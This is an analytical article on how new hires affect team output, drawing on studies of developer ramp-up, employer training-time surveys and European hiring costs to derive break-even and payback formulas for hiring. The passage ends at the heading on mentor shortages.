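The agreement between lines of code and self-ratings supports using lines of code to track ordinary progress, but it cannot show when someone is able to do the hardest work. The evidence is limited because almost anything that grows with time at a company, such as the number of colleagues a newcomer knows by name, will rise along with self-ratings. Self-ratings are also an imperfect standard, since a newcomer may feel confident about a task without knowing what can go wrong.

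The researchers warned against using either measure to judge one person, because individual results were "highly erratic and noisy". For example, a developer may spend two weeks tracing a fault and fix it by changing one line, then submit 2,000 lines of simple code the week after.

Averaging over many people removes much of this noise. Suppose one developer's monthly figure is typically 50 percent too high or too low. If the errors are independent, the typical error in an average over n developers is 50 percent divided by the square root of n. That is 5 percent for 100 new hires, which is good enough to compare two training programmes, but about 22 percent for five. A small team that hires one or two people a year has no use for the measure and will learn more by looking at the work.

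Google used the measures to study the move to remote onboarding at the start of the pandemic, and found that new engineers took three to six weeks longer to ramp up. DX does not give the total ramp-up time, so it is unclear how large the delay was in proportion. The pandemic also closed schools, and the colleagues who would have answered questions were adjusting to working from home too, so a planned remote programme in an ordinary year might cause less delay.

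The Microsoft researchers reported a similar pattern before the pandemic, in their 2017 paper. New hires who worked near the core development team did better at first than those who worked elsewhere, but this advantage also faded over time.

Newcomers produce some work while they are learning, so a six-week delay loses less than six weeks of work. If output climbs steadily from nothing, a delay of three to six weeks means the employer loses one and a half to three weeks of one person's output for each hire, plus any time colleagues spend giving extra help.

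### What code counts miss

New developers do much work that never appears as submitted code. In *Novice Software Developers, All Over Again*, Begel and Simon (2008) spent two months shadowing developers in their first six months at Microsoft, who debugged, designed and dealt with their teams as well as writing code. Developers who answered the later Microsoft survey also listed testing, sorting bug reports, reviewing code, building prototypes and writing proposals. A newcomer who does these things well helps the team, but a count of check-ins doesn't measure that help.

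Counts also depend on how much code there is to write. Some Microsoft developers said that people who join just after a product's release take longer to ramp up, because little new code is needed then. These newcomers' counts may rise slowly even if they are learning as fast as other new hires.

The counts don't measure much of what newcomers have to learn. The IBM newcomers needed to know the detailed design of individual components to tell whether a change was correct and what else it would affect. Dagenais and colleagues found that this design was often the least documented part of the project. Teams usually presented the overall architecture in a newcomer's first days, but newcomers understood it only after working with it for some time.

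New developers can also run into more difficulty after a period of improvement. *Factors Impacting Developer Efficiency* (2026) repeatedly asked developers what was getting in the way of their work. Problems with technical knowledge and finding information declined as the developers became familiar with their employers' systems. But the share who reported a lack of technical knowledge rose from 11.1 percent in week 9 to 29.6 percent in week 10, which the paper attributes to new demands, project changes or more complex work. The increase may involve very few developers, since those percentages would fit a rise from three to eight people in a group of 27. It is still a reason not to declare a newcomer fully productive after one good month, because someone who has mastered one part of a system may need help again when the next project starts.

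Measuring output by the amount of code also gives a newcomer who submits a clumsy 500-line change more credit than one who solves the same problem in 50 lines. If a colleague later has to repair the change, the repair counts as the colleague's output, and the team appears to have done two pieces of work instead of one. Newer milestones, such as the number of days until a developer's tenth pull request, share this weakness because they measure how soon code arrives, regardless of whether anyone needed it.

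For a team that wants to know how a hire will affect its output, the most serious gap in the records is the time colleagues spend helping. If a mentor spends an afternoon working with a newcomer, who then submits the fix, the records count it all as the newcomer's work and so overstate what the newcomer can do alone. The mentor also submits less code that day.

This can also distort the standard against which researchers measure newcomers, which at Microsoft was the median output of existing employees in the same product group. In the group where 49 percent of the developers were new hires, many existing employees presumably spent part of their time training them. If that reduced their check-ins, it also lowered the median that newcomers had to reach, so a group that lost a lot of work to training could appear to have quick learners.

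## How much of incumbents' time newcomers take

In surveys of American employers, supervisors and co-workers together spent about 75 to 90 hours helping the average new hire during the first three months, or 15 to 18 percent of one full-time person's working time. The share is higher in the first weeks and in jobs for graduates, and German firms report considerably more. These figures are employers' estimates, because hardly any employer records the time people spend answering questions. The evidence that helping others lowers a person's own output comes mainly from one retailer's code records and a randomized training programme at a government agency.

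### What American employers reported

Barron, Berger and Black (1997), in *On-the-Job Training*, compared two telephone surveys of employers, from 1982 and 1992. The 1982 survey covered employers at 23 sites across the United States who had taken part in an earlier government survey. The 1992 survey used a national sample and had complete answers from 1,288 workplaces.

In both years, employers described the last person they had hired. They estimated how many hours managers and supervisors had spent away from other activities to give that person informal training or extra supervision in the first three months. They separately estimated the hours co-workers had spent away from their normal work. The estimates therefore count time that incumbents lost from their own jobs, as a measure of training load should.

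| Average per new hire, first three months | 1982 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Informal training by managers and supervisors | 49.3 hours | 59.4 hours |
| Informal training by co-workers | 26.3 hours | 32.8 hours |
| **Incumbents' time, total** | **75.6 hours** | **92.2 hours** |
| Newcomer's time watching others work | 54.5 hours | 40.7 hours |
| Formal training at the workplace | 11.9 hours | 13.6 hours |
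| Time to become fully trained, mean | 20.2 weeks | 22.2 weeks |
| Time to become fully trained, median | 6.75 weeks | 6 weeks |

Barron and colleagues usually quote the total for all kinds of training, which was about 142 hours in 1982 and 150 in 1992. Those totals overstate the time incumbents spend on training because they include the hours newcomers spend watching other people work. Newcomers produce less while they watch, but the person they watch can often carry on as usual. Formal training takes up a trainer's time, but one trainer may teach several people at once, and employers did not report how many.

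Incumbents spent 22 percent more hours on newcomers in 1992 than in 1982, but this is weak evidence that newcomers needed more help than before. The 1982 survey deliberately included many low-paid workers and covered only places where the government was planning employment programmes. In the samples that Barron and colleagues analysed in detail, a tenth of the 1982 hires had a college degree, compared with a quarter of the 1992 hires, and graduates received more training in both years.

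Most of the jobs were simple. Half of the employers surveyed in 1992 estimated that someone with the right schooling but no experience of the job would need six weeks or less to become fully trained. The mean estimate was 22 weeks, because a tenth of employers said a year or more. Research and software development are closer to the jobs that take a year or more to learn than to the typical one.

In 1992, jobs held by college graduates took an average of 37 weeks to learn, compared with 19 weeks for those held by high school graduates. College graduates also received about 60 percent more training in their first three months than high school graduates of similar age and experience at workplaces of similar size. In 1982, the difference was 56 percent.

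### Turning hours into a training load

An incumbent who works 40 hours a week has 13 × 40 = 520 working hours in three months. The average training load over that period in 1992 was therefore

m = (59.4 + 32.8) / 520 = 0.18.

The 1982 figures give a load of 75.6 / 520, or 0.15. Barron and colleagues suspected that many employers thought of three months as 12 weeks. If so, the 1992 load would be slightly higher, at 0.19.

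A load of 0.18 is about seven hours a week. Based on the 1992 averages, supervisors spent about four and a half of those hours and co-workers two and a half.

The load was probably about 0.25 for graduates and 0.15 for non-graduates. These estimates follow from the overall average of 0.18 if a quarter of new hires were graduates and each took up 60 percent more of incumbents' time than other hires did. This assumes that incumbents' hours rise in proportion to total training hours, which Barron and colleagues did not test separately.

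The amount of help varied a great deal between hires. Among the 1992 hires who got any informal training from supervisors, the median was 30 hours, less than half the mean of 65.5, but a tenth of them got at least 160 hours, a load of 0.31 or more from supervisors alone. A large firm can plan around the average because hires who need little help offset those who need a lot, but a team that hires one person a year should allow for the possibility that this person will need two or three times as much help as the average newcomer.

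The estimates are also rough. In 1993, Barron and colleagues interviewed both the employer and the new hire about the same job, each several times during the first month. On average, employers reported 26.9 hours of supervisors' time and newcomers reported 25.6. For co-workers' time, the gap was wider, at 26.3 and 19.7 hours. Perhaps some newcomers did not count asking a colleague a question as training.

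However, the two people in each pair often disagreed. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.18 for supervisors' time and 0.38 for co-workers' time. One manager's estimate for one newcomer is therefore unreliable, but the average over a few hundred hires is probably about right.

### How fast the load falls

Newcomers take up much more of their colleagues' time at the start than they do later. In the 1993 survey, employers reported that supervisors and co-workers spent 53.2 hours helping a newcomer in the first four weeks. That is a load of 0.33, or about a third of the 160 hours a full-time employee works in that time. Based on the newcomers' own answers, the load was 0.28.

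*The Impact of Previous Training on Productivity and Wages* (Bishop, 1994) used a 1987 postal survey of small-business owners. Owners said that they or an employee had spent an average of 18.4 hours training or closely supervising the newcomer in the first week, and 54.6 hours over the next six months. This is 46% of a 40-hour week in the first week and an average of about 5% over the following 26 weeks. The later figure is probably too low, because Bishop treated many blank answers as zero.

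These surveys covered different firms, but a single curve fits most of their results. Suppose the training load starts at m0 and halves every h weeks, so that after t weeks it is

m(t) = m0 × 2^(−t/h).

With m0 = 0.47 and h = 3.7 weeks, the average load is 0.33 over the first four weeks and 0.18 over the first 13, which matches what employers reported in 1993 and 1992. The same curve gives 0.43 for the first week, close to Bishop's 0.46, and an average of 0.08 for the next six months, somewhat more than the owners reported.

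The load probably falls more slowly in jobs that take longer to learn. College graduates' jobs took about twice as long to learn as high school graduates' jobs. If the load starts at 0.47 but halves every 7.4 weeks instead of every 3.7, it averages 0.27 over the first three months, close to the estimate of 0.25 for college graduates. After three months it is still 0.14, compared with 0.04 if it halves every 3.7 weeks.

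In the 1992 survey, 22 percent of all new hires were still getting informal training from supervisors after 12 weeks, and 16 percent were still getting it from co-workers. Employers reported only the hours in the first three months, so their totals leave out any later training.

Newcomers with relevant experience need less help. Bishop used the 1982 survey to compare pairs of people whom the same employer had hired for the same job. Five years of relevant experience, rather than five years of unrelated work, cut the cost of training by about a third and raised the newcomer's productivity by 25 percent in the first two weeks. By the time of the interview, typically a year or so later, the productivity advantage had shrunk to 8 or 9 percent. A team that hires someone experienced may therefore gain as much from the time its incumbents save as from the newcomer's own work.

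The 1982 employers also rated how productive their new hires were, on a scale where 100 was the most anyone in that position could achieve. The average was 49 in the first two weeks, 65 over the next 11 weeks and 75 at the time of the interview. If these ratings are right, the average hire in an ordinary job produced about enough from the start to make up for the help they received. But employers could not give a rating below zero, even to a newcomer whose mistakes did more harm than their work did good.

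### German and Swiss hiring costs

*The Structure of Hiring Costs in Germany* (Muehlemann and Pfeifer, 2013) measures the same burden in money, using a survey of 1,001 German firms with at least five employees that had recently hired skilled workers. Filling one vacancy cost an average of about 4,700 euros, or more than eight weeks' wages. About a third of this went on recruitment, such as advertising the job and interviewing candidates. The rest was the output the firm lost while the newcomer was learning and the cost of any courses. Newcomers took an average of 3.75 months to become fully productive.

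Muehlemann and Pfeifer did not count the time colleagues spent helping. Aepli, Muehlemann and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Hiring Costs for Skilled Workers on Apprenticeship Training*, added it as a separate cost called disruption. They multiplied the hours incumbents spent informally training the newcomer by those incumbents' wages. With disruption included, hiring a skilled worker cost about a third of a year's salary in Germany and a quarter in Switzerland.

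| Average cost per hire (euros) | Search | Newcomer's adaptation | Disruption of colleagues | Total | Disruption in months of a skilled worker's pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2012/13 | 925–1,117 | 3,413–3,701 | 3,981–4,842 | 8,320–9,660 | 1.9–2.1 |
| Germany, 2017/18 | 1,144–1,237 | 3,780–4,114 | 5,044–5,751 | 9,969–11,102 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Switzerland, 2009 | 3,516–3,686 | 9,013–11,995 | 3,452–4,265 | 16,151–19,777 | 0.6–0.8 |
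| Switzerland, 2016 | 2,699–2,884 | 9,445–10,107 | 3,513–3,862 | 15,843–16,668 | 0.7 |

The two ends of each range are the averages for firms that train apprentices and firms that do not.

The later German totals are about twice the earlier 4,700 euros, almost entirely because they include disruption. Without it, the 2012/13 totals would be about 4,300 and 4,800 euros. The earlier study left out about half of the cost, so anyone who uses its figure to plan a small team will miss the part that falls on existing staff.

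Dividing the cost of disruption by a skilled worker's monthly pay gives a rough measure of the time colleagues lost. In Germany it was about two months per hire, or nearly 350 hours, almost four times the American figure for 1992. In Switzerland it was about 0.7 months, or 120 hours. If colleagues gave all this help during the adaptation period, which Muehlemann and Pfeifer report averaged 3.75 months in both countries, the average training load was 0.5 to 0.6 in Germany and 0.17 to 0.20 in Switzerland.

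The Swiss figures agree well with the American ones. The German estimate of the load may be too high, partly because managers did some of the helping, and their time costs more than a skilled worker's, so the same sum of money represents fewer hours. Help may also have continued after the adaptation period, in which case the same hours were spread over a longer time. A minority of firms with very large costs must have raised the average, because the standard deviation of German disruption costs was well above the mean.

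None of this obviously explains why German firms reported about three times as much lost time as Swiss ones. The two countries have similar apprenticeship systems, and both surveys covered workers with vocational qualifications. In Germany, colleagues' lost time cost more than the newcomer's own slow start, while in Switzerland it cost less than half as much. It is safer to treat the German figure as a sign of how much of colleagues' time newcomers can take than to dismiss it.

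Incumbents also spend time interviewing candidates, but this isn't part of the training load, which is counted from the newcomer's first day. In most of these surveys, search cost about half a month of a skilled worker's pay per hire, although that also includes advertisements and agency fees.

### Whether each extra hire costs more

A team that hires several people at once might pay more for each of them. Muehlemann and Pfeifer found that hiring 1 percent more people was associated with a 1.33 percent increase in a firm's total hiring costs. At that rate, doubling the number of hires would multiply the total cost by about 2.5 and raise the cost per hire by about a quarter.

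The evidence that cost per hire rises with the number of hires is stronger for recruitment than for training. When Muehlemann and Pfeifer analysed the two parts of the cost separately, recruitment cost per hire clearly rose with the number of hires. The estimate for adaptation was similar in size but so imprecise that the true effect could be zero. Firms that hired more people reported a larger gap between the productivity of new and established workers, but their newcomers did not take longer to adapt. The study also compared different firms at one point in time, so firms that hire many people may have higher costs for some other reason.

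Nobody in that survey reported the time colleagues lost, which is the hiring cost most likely to rise when a small team hires quickly. It could also fall, as Brooks assumed, because a colleague can explain something once to two newcomers who start in the same week. The German data don't show which effect is stronger.

### What teaching costs senior engineers

When an employer reports 90 hours of help, the people who helped may not have produced any less. Senior people might have answered questions when they would otherwise have done little, or worked later to catch up. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais could check this in the 2026 version of *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* because they had records of both the help engineers gave and the code those engineers wrote.

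One study examined software engineers at a large American online retailer, where colleagues must review every change to important code before it goes live. Reviewers comment on particular lines, and the company encourages senior staff to explain their reasons so that the engineer who wrote the code learns from them. In 70 percent of reviews, the reviewer had been at the company longer than the code's author. Between August 2019 and December 2020, 1,055 engineers made 29,809 changes and received 174,014 comments.

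#### When the offices closed

Before the pandemic, some teams sat together in one building, while others were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Often this depended only on whether a desk near the team was free when someone joined. When the offices closed in 2020, everyone worked from home, so only the teams that had sat together lost that proximity. The researchers compared how much the two kinds of team changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected both equally, such as the general disruption of the pandemic.

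While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team received 23.9 percent more comments on each change than those who didn't, or about two more. After the closure they lost most of this advantage. The closure changed everyone's distance from other teams equally, and comments from people on those teams didn't follow the same pattern. This makes it unlikely that the teams in one building just had work that needed more review.

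The extra teaching reduced senior engineers' output. While the offices were open, those who sat with their teams made 0.76 fewer changes a month to the company's main code than senior engineers on split teams. Junior engineers wrote about the same amount in either arrangement. Once everyone was at home, the gap between the senior engineers disappeared, and the output of those who had sat with their teams rose by 0.58 changes a month relative to the others.

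#### When the offices reopened

The company called its staff back to the office for two days a week in 2022 and three days in 2023. This let the researchers make a second comparison, between teams whose members all worked at headquarters and teams with at least one member elsewhere. The two-day rule had little effect, probably because engineers came in only 0.6 days a week on average. Under the three-day rule, engineers whose teams could sit together wrote 11.7 percent fewer changes than those on scattered teams. Experienced engineers accounted for the drop, while those with less time at the company showed no clear difference.

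The extra teaching seems to have improved the code. Under the three-day rule, engineers on teams that sat together were 2.2 percentage points less likely to add files that someone later deleted, which happened in 15 percent of all changes. They were also 1.4 points less likely to make a change with a fault so serious that the company immediately undid it, which happened in 3.5 percent of changes. The gains were about twice as large for younger engineers and those newer to the company.

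Some of the improvement from senior engineers' teaching in 2019 lasted a year or more. During the closure, when everyone received similar amounts of feedback, engineers who had previously sat with their teams still introduced fewer faults.

#### How large the cost is

In the later records, which cover all the code engineers worked on, the loss was 0.91 changes a month, or 11.7 percent, so the comparison group must have been making nearly eight. That percentage is a better guide to the size of the effect than comparing the earlier loss of 0.76 changes a month with the roughly two that engineers typically made to the main code, because the records from before the closure leave out their work on other code. The 11.7 percent is an average over senior and junior engineers, however, and understates the loss for the seniors.

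Emanuel and colleagues compared teams that sat closer together with teams that sat further apart, not teams with and without new hires, so neither figure measures how much output colleagues lose by training one newcomer. Senior engineers on scattered teams also reviewed code and answered questions, so the comparison captures only the additional teaching that happens when people sit together. It may also capture ordinary chat and interruptions, although those would presumably have slowed the junior engineers too. The study does show that teaching reduces the output of the people who do it.

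Only one of its results concerns new hires directly. In 16 teams whose members had all sat together, a newcomer could not get a desk near the others, which split the team and moved many of its meetings online. The original members, who still sat together, then gave one another about 1.7 fewer comments per change, compared with teams that hired someone without being split. The estimate is uncertain because there were so few teams, but it suggests that a hire can disrupt a team in ways that a count of training hours would not include.

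The records end in mid-2024, so they are a weaker guide to teams in which AI tools now do part of the reviewing.

### Why mentors are hard to replace

Teams spend this time because one-to-one help works. For *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects* (1998), Sim and Holt interviewed four recently hired developers at a large software company and concluded that mentoring was effective. Interviews with four people at one company cannot show how effective it is or how many hours it takes, but later interviews also support mentoring. In *Effective team onboarding in Agile software development*, all but two of the developers interviewed had had a mentor, and one called mentoring the most important way to help newcomers.

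Besides answering technical questions, those mentors advised newcomers on how the team worked and how to deal with colleagues, and gave them feedback on their progress. An employer estimating training hours may easily leave out a conversation about a difficult colleague, even though it takes as long as one about code. Most of the mentors were experienced, but two had been in the job for less than six months.

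### When staff need less help

In *Training, Communications Patterns, and Spillovers Inside Organizations*, Espinosa and Stanton (2022) tested whether senior people get more done when less skilled colleagues stop asking them questions. They studied a Colombian government agency with 526 frontline workers and 129 managers. The agency chose 63 frontline workers by lottery and gave each of them 120 hours of training over 16 weeks, mostly in legal analysis, writing and their own specialism. An independent unit set weekly goals for everyone and scored how well they met them. Managers' goals did not depend on how well their staff performed.

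Before the training, managers who received more emails from frontline workers tended to score lower on their own goals. Four to six months after the training, the trained workers' average score had risen from 71.9 to 78.5 percent, while the untrained workers' average had hardly changed. The trained workers also sent their managers far fewer emails and began to help their untrained colleagues, which spared managers some questions from them too. Managers' scores rose from 70.8 to 73.0 percent, with the largest gains among those who had been in closest contact with the trained workers.

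On their more cautious estimate, Espinosa and Stanton attribute about one percentage point of the managers' 2.2-point gain to the training, and on the other they attribute all of it. Even on the cautious estimate, about 45 percent of the programme's total benefit came from the managers' own work, which an evaluation of only the people who took the course would have missed. The agency paid managers more than twice as much as frontline workers, and the researchers' model gives managers' tasks correspondingly more weight.

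The trained workers were not new hires, and hardly anyone joined or left the agency during the study. The result is still useful because the lottery makes it unlikely that anything except the training caused the change. It also shows that established staff ask for help, so a newcomer's training load should count only the help beyond what an incumbent in the same job would ask for.

### A range for the training load

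| Evidence | Period after hiring | Average training load |
|---|---|---|
| US employers, 1982 (Barron and colleagues) | First 13 weeks | 0.15 |
| US employers, 1992 (Barron and colleagues) | First 13 weeks | 0.18 |
| College graduates, estimated from the 1992 survey | First 13 weeks | 0.25 |
| US employers, 1993 (Barron and colleagues) | First 4 weeks | 0.33 |
| US small-business owners, 1987 (Bishop) | First week | 0.46 |
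| US small-business owners, 1987 (Bishop) | Next 26 weeks | 0.05 |
| Swiss firms, 2009 and 2016 (Aepli and colleagues) | About 3.75 months | 0.17–0.20 |
| German firms, 2012/13 and 2017/18 (Aepli and colleagues) | About 3.75 months | 0.5–0.6 |

For most skilled jobs, a reasonable range for the average training load over the first three months is 0.15 to 0.3, with work that usually requires a degree towards the top. The load starts at nearly 0.5 and falls to between 0.05 and 0.15 by the end of the third month. A cautious manager would also check whether the team could cope with an average of 0.5, which German firms report as normal and some American newcomers exceed.

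The starting load is close to the one half in Brooks's example, but it declines week by week instead of ending after a month.

The load falls unevenly on the team. In both American surveys, managers and supervisors gave about two thirds of the help. At the online retailer, the engineers whose output fell were the senior ones. In a team of four, a load of 0.3 is 7.5 percent of the team's working time, but 30 percent of one person's time if the same colleague does all the teaching. If two newcomers start with the same mentor on the same day, the mentor will have almost no time for other work in the first week.

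An hour of a senior person's time is also usually worth more than an hour of a typical colleague's. Bishop allowed for this by counting each supervisor hour as 1.5 co-worker hours, which raises the 1992 load from 0.18 to 0.23. The adjustment may be too small for a research group where only one or two people can do the hardest work. If one of them spends 30 percent of the week teaching, the group loses 30 percent of that person's hardest work, and colleagues with spare time cannot make it up.

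## Calculating when a new hire pays back

On the first day, a new hire who produces nothing and takes up half of a colleague's time lowers the team's output by half a person's work. If the new hire's output rises steadily to full productivity over a year while the training time falls steadily to zero, the new hire breaks even after four months and has made up the early loss after eight. The calculation requires only three numbers: the new hire's relative output on arrival (p0), the training load on arrival (m0) and the ramp-up time (T).

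### One new hire

Suppose that relative output rises in a straight line from p0 to 1 over the ramp-up time, while the training load falls in a straight line from m0 to zero. After t months,

p = p0 + (1 − p0)t/T

m = m0(1 − t/T).

Let a = m0 − p0, which is how far the team's output falls on the day the newcomer starts. Subtracting the second line from the first gives the net contribution:

p − m = −a + (1 + a)t/T.

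The newcomer breaks even when this equals zero, at

t = aT/(1 + a).

Payback takes exactly twice as long as breaking even if a is between 0 and 1. Net contribution rises in a straight line, so after the break-even point the gain takes as long to match the loss as the loss took to build up. If a is zero or less, output never falls. If a is more than 1, the newcomer reaches full productivity before making up the loss, and payback takes T(1 + a)/2.

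If a team of six incumbents hires one person with T = 12 months, p0 = 0 and m0 = 0.5, then a is 0.5, the break-even point is at 0.5 × 12/1.5 = 4 months, and payback is at 8 months. The accumulated loss is largest at the break-even point, where it equals a²T/(2(1 + a)), or one person-month. By the end of the year, the newcomer has added a net three person-months.

The starting load of 0.5 is close to what American employers reported, but assuming zero initial output is pessimistic for most jobs. A newcomer who starts at a quarter of full output and needs the same help breaks even after 2.4 months and pays back after 4.8. Both times are proportional to T, so a two-year ramp-up would double them.

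### Several hires at once

If the six incumbents hire three people on the same day, training them takes up the time of one and a half incumbents. Output immediately falls by a quarter, from 6 to 4.5, and reaches 9 after a year.

| Months after hiring | Net contribution of each newcomer | Output of the whole team | Accumulated gain or loss from all three (person-months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 4.50 | 0 |
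| 2 | −0.25 | 5.25 | −2.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.00 | −3.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 6.75 | −2.25 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 7.50 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 8.25 | 3.75 |
| 12 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 9.00 |

The number of hires changes the depth of the fall but not how long it lasts. Each hire lowers output by a, so k hires lower the output of V incumbents by ka. A team that will accept a fall of at most a fraction d can therefore take on about

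k = dV/a

people at a time. With six incumbents and a = 0.5, a team that can tolerate a 25 percent fall can hire three people. At 10 percent, the formula gives 1.2, which in practice means one.

Spreading the hires out makes the drop in output smaller but delays the gain. If the team hires one person every four months, each newcomer starts just as the previous one breaks even, and output never drops below 5.5. But the team gains only two person-months in the first year, compared with nine if all three start together. A team that can withstand the larger drop gets more done by hiring everyone at once, provided its current members can train three people at the same time.

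### What it means for output to fall

People who disagree about whether hiring lowers output may be thinking of different periods. Output falls immediately after any hire whose a is above zero.

New hires can lower a team's total output over a short period and raise it over a longer one. Suppose the team of six has a deadline in six months and hires three people today. By the deadline it completes 33.75 person-months of work instead of 36, a loss of about 6 percent. A manager who looks only at the last month would conclude that the hires had helped, because by the deadline the team is completing 6.75 person-months of work per month, up from 6 before the hiring. If the deadline were a year away, the hires would raise total output from 72 person-months to 81.

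In this calculation, hiring can't permanently lower a team's output, because every new hire eventually adds one person's full output. A permanent fall would require something the calculation leaves out, such as time lost to coordination that outweighs what new people produce, hires who never become useful, or existing staff who leave because of the extra work.

### Curved learning and unequal incumbents

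Few people improve at a constant rate. In *The Incremental Employee Contribution Model*, an employee's value to the firm is negative on the first day, becomes positive and then levels off. Newcomers who learn this way pay back sooner because they make most of their progress early. If the newcomer in the example closes 90 percent of the gap to full productivity in 12 months, by closing the same share of the remaining gap each month, payback takes 4.6 months instead of 8.

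A slow start delays payback. Some newcomers at IBM waited up to two months for working tools. If the newcomer in the example produces nothing for the first two months while taking up half of a colleague's time, then improves steadily over the remaining ten months, payback takes more than ten months.

The training load may also fall much faster than output rises. American employers' estimates suggest that most of the load is gone after three months, even in jobs that take far longer to learn. If the load in the example falls to zero in three months while output still takes 12 months to reach its full level, the newcomer breaks even after two months and pays back after a little more than four.

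| Change to the example | Break-even point (months) | Payback time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 8 |
| Training ends after three months | 2 | 4.2 |
| Fast early progress that levels off | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| Each added person costs colleagues a tenth of a person's work permanently | 4.8 | 9.6 |
| No progress for the first two months | 5.3 | 10.3 |
| Trainers' time is worth 1.5 times a typical incumbent's | 5.1 | 10.3 |

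The last row of the table adjusts for who does the training. The formulas give equal weight to all six incumbents' time, but senior people usually do most of the teaching. If their time is worth 1.5 times a typical incumbent's, the starting load rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

dV/a also overstates how many people a team can hire at once when incumbents differ in what they can do. If only two of the six can teach, four simultaneous hires would at first take up all of those two people's time. For a team that accepts a one-third fall in output, the formula would still give a limit of four hires, even if the two teachers are the only people who can do the team's hardest work.

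### The lasting cost of a larger team

If each added person permanently reduces colleagues' output by c through extra coordination, the new hire's net contribution is lower by c throughout. The break-even point becomes (a + c)T/(1 + a), and payback still takes twice that long, provided it comes within the ramp-up time. If c is a tenth of a fully productive person's output, payback in the example takes 9.6 months instead of 8. If c is 1 or more, the team never recovers, because even a fully productive new hire adds nothing overall.

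Simulation models differ widely on how fast the burden of coordination grows with headcount. *Managing R&D in a High-Growth Company* (Richardson, 1981) models the engineering department of a data-communications equipment maker. Richardson assumed that the total burden of organization and communication, including reporting, budgeting and interviewing, grows in proportion to the number of engineers raised to the power 1.2, so doubling the department raises the burden per engineer by only about 15 percent.

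On that assumption, if the six incumbents spend 15 percent of their time on coordination, a team of nine spends about 16.3 percent. Nine fully productive people then produce as much as 8.9 would without the extra coordination. The loss is too small to affect a hiring decision.

By contrast, under the assumptions of McGill University's student exercise *Forrester System Dynamics Modelling of Software Development Processes*, training never lowers the team's output. Three experienced programmers take on new colleagues who need 20 days to become experienced. Each newcomer takes up a quarter of an experienced programmer's time but starts with two thirds of that programmer's output, so each adds a net 0.42 or so of an experienced programmer's output from the first day.

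Output can still fall when people are added, because the exercise assumes that the percentage of time each person spends communicating equals the square of the team's size. A team of ten would therefore spend all its time communicating and produce nothing. Adding two people raises output by about 5 percent at once and by 37 percent after training. Adding five lowers output by a third at first, and after training it is only about 5 percent above its original level.

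McGill University calls the formula naive, and it assumes much more coordination time than counting pairs of colleagues would justify. If each pair needs a fixed amount of time, the time each person spends coordinating grows only in proportion to the size of the team, but in the exercise it grows with the square of the team's size. The results show that enough coordination time can produce Brooks's law even without the effect of training, but they are little evidence of how much time real teams spend coordinating.

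### Hires who fail or leave early

A hire who leaves before the payback time takes up more of the team's work time than they contribute. In the example, the team loses one person-month if a hire improves as expected but leaves after four months, and nothing if they leave after eight. These figures exclude salary and recruitment time. About 27 percent of people in high-knowledge jobs at Danish firms leave within their first year, which means many teams must lose some hires before payback.

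If the newcomer leaves after four months and an equally good replacement starts the same day, the replacement has to make up the first person's loss as well as their own. The team then breaks even 13.7 months after the original hire, instead of eight.

The loss is larger if the newcomer never improves. If someone produces nothing and takes up half of a colleague's time for six months, then leaves, the team loses three person-months of work. A successful hire adds three person-months in the first year, so one failure cancels one success, and a team whose hires fail half the time would gain nothing from hiring in that year.

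If four out of five hires succeed and the fifth leaves after six unproductive months, average payback rises from 8 months to 9.3. But a team that makes one hire will either recover its loss in eight months or lose three person-months that it never recovers. It would lose less by letting a failing hire go sooner, although in the first two months a slow starter may look the same as someone who will never learn the job.

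A team loses far more work when an incumbent leaves than when a newcomer does. Even if a newcomer with the example's figures starts the day an incumbent leaves, the team loses 12 person-months of the incumbent's work over the next year and gains three from the replacement, a net loss of nine person-months.

### Steady growth

A team that keeps hiring has newcomers at different stages. Modellers usually handle this with an aging chain, which divides staff into groups and tracks how many people move from one to the next. *Business Dynamics* (Sterman, 2000), a textbook on simulating organizations, uses aging chains to model promotion and on-the-job training. *Molecules of Structure* (Hines, 2004) describes a version with three groups (rookies, experienced staff and grey hairs), each with its own productivity. Hines calls it a common way to represent the difficulties of a company that has to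 grow quickly.

Two groups are enough to show how growth affects training. Let N be the number of newcomers and V the number of incumbents. Newcomers take an average of τ years to become incumbents, so N/τ of them do so each year. Incumbents leave at a rate q, so the team loses qV of them a year. For the number of incumbents to grow at a rate g, the new incumbents must replace those who leave and add gV more:

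N/τ = (g + q)V.

The ratio of newcomers to incumbents is therefore

N/V = (g + q)τ.

A team that doubles every year has a growth rate of ln 2, or about 0.69, because growth compounds during the year. If newcomers take a year to learn the job and no incumbents leave, there are 0.69 newcomers for every incumbent. If incumbents leave at a rate of 0.2 a year, the ratio rises to 0.89.

Departures have the same effect on the ratio as growth. A team that isn't growing but loses a fifth of its incumbents each year has one newcomer for every five incumbents. If the team has six posts, a newcomer always holds one of them. That newcomer's net contribution averages a quarter of a person's work over the ramp-up, so the team produces about 5.25 people's work instead of 6. Vincent and Straver (2022), in *Determining the Required Training Capacity Within a Military Establishment*, study this problem for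 armed forces that have a cap on total numbers and must decide how many positions to set aside for recruits in training.

Hines allows for departures from every group, including newcomers. When newcomers leave, the team still needs the same number of them at any time to produce enough new incumbents, but it has to hire more people to maintain that number. With six incumbents and no growth, the team hires 1.2 people a year if every newcomer stays. If newcomers leave at a rate of 0.25 a year, it has to hire 1.5 a year.

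#### Why the simple ratio is too low

The two-group model treats all newcomers alike, so someone hired yesterday is as likely to become an incumbent today as someone hired 11 months ago. Lahteenmaa-Swerdlyk, Bourque and Wesolkowski criticize this as unrealistic in *Workforce Modelling with Experience Accumulation*. If newcomers took an average of 12 months to become incumbents, about 8 percent would do so in their first month, while 14 percent would still be newcomers after two years.

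Lahteenmaa-Swerdlyk and colleagues divide training into stages that every newcomer completes in order. With more stages, training times are closer to the average, and in the limit everyone takes the same time.

The change makes no difference to a team of constant size, but it matters a great deal to a fast-growing one. Suppose a team doubles every year, nobody leaves and everyone takes exactly a year to learn the job. The people who were there a year ago are now the incumbents and make up half the team, so the ratio of new hires to incumbents is 1. A model with a single learning stage gives 0.69, and one with five stages gives 0.91.

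With the training figures from the example, this team's newcomers take up 28 percent of incumbents' time. Six incumbents and six newcomers together do about as much work as seven people, but the team pays 12 salaries. Output still doubles every year.

### When mentors run short

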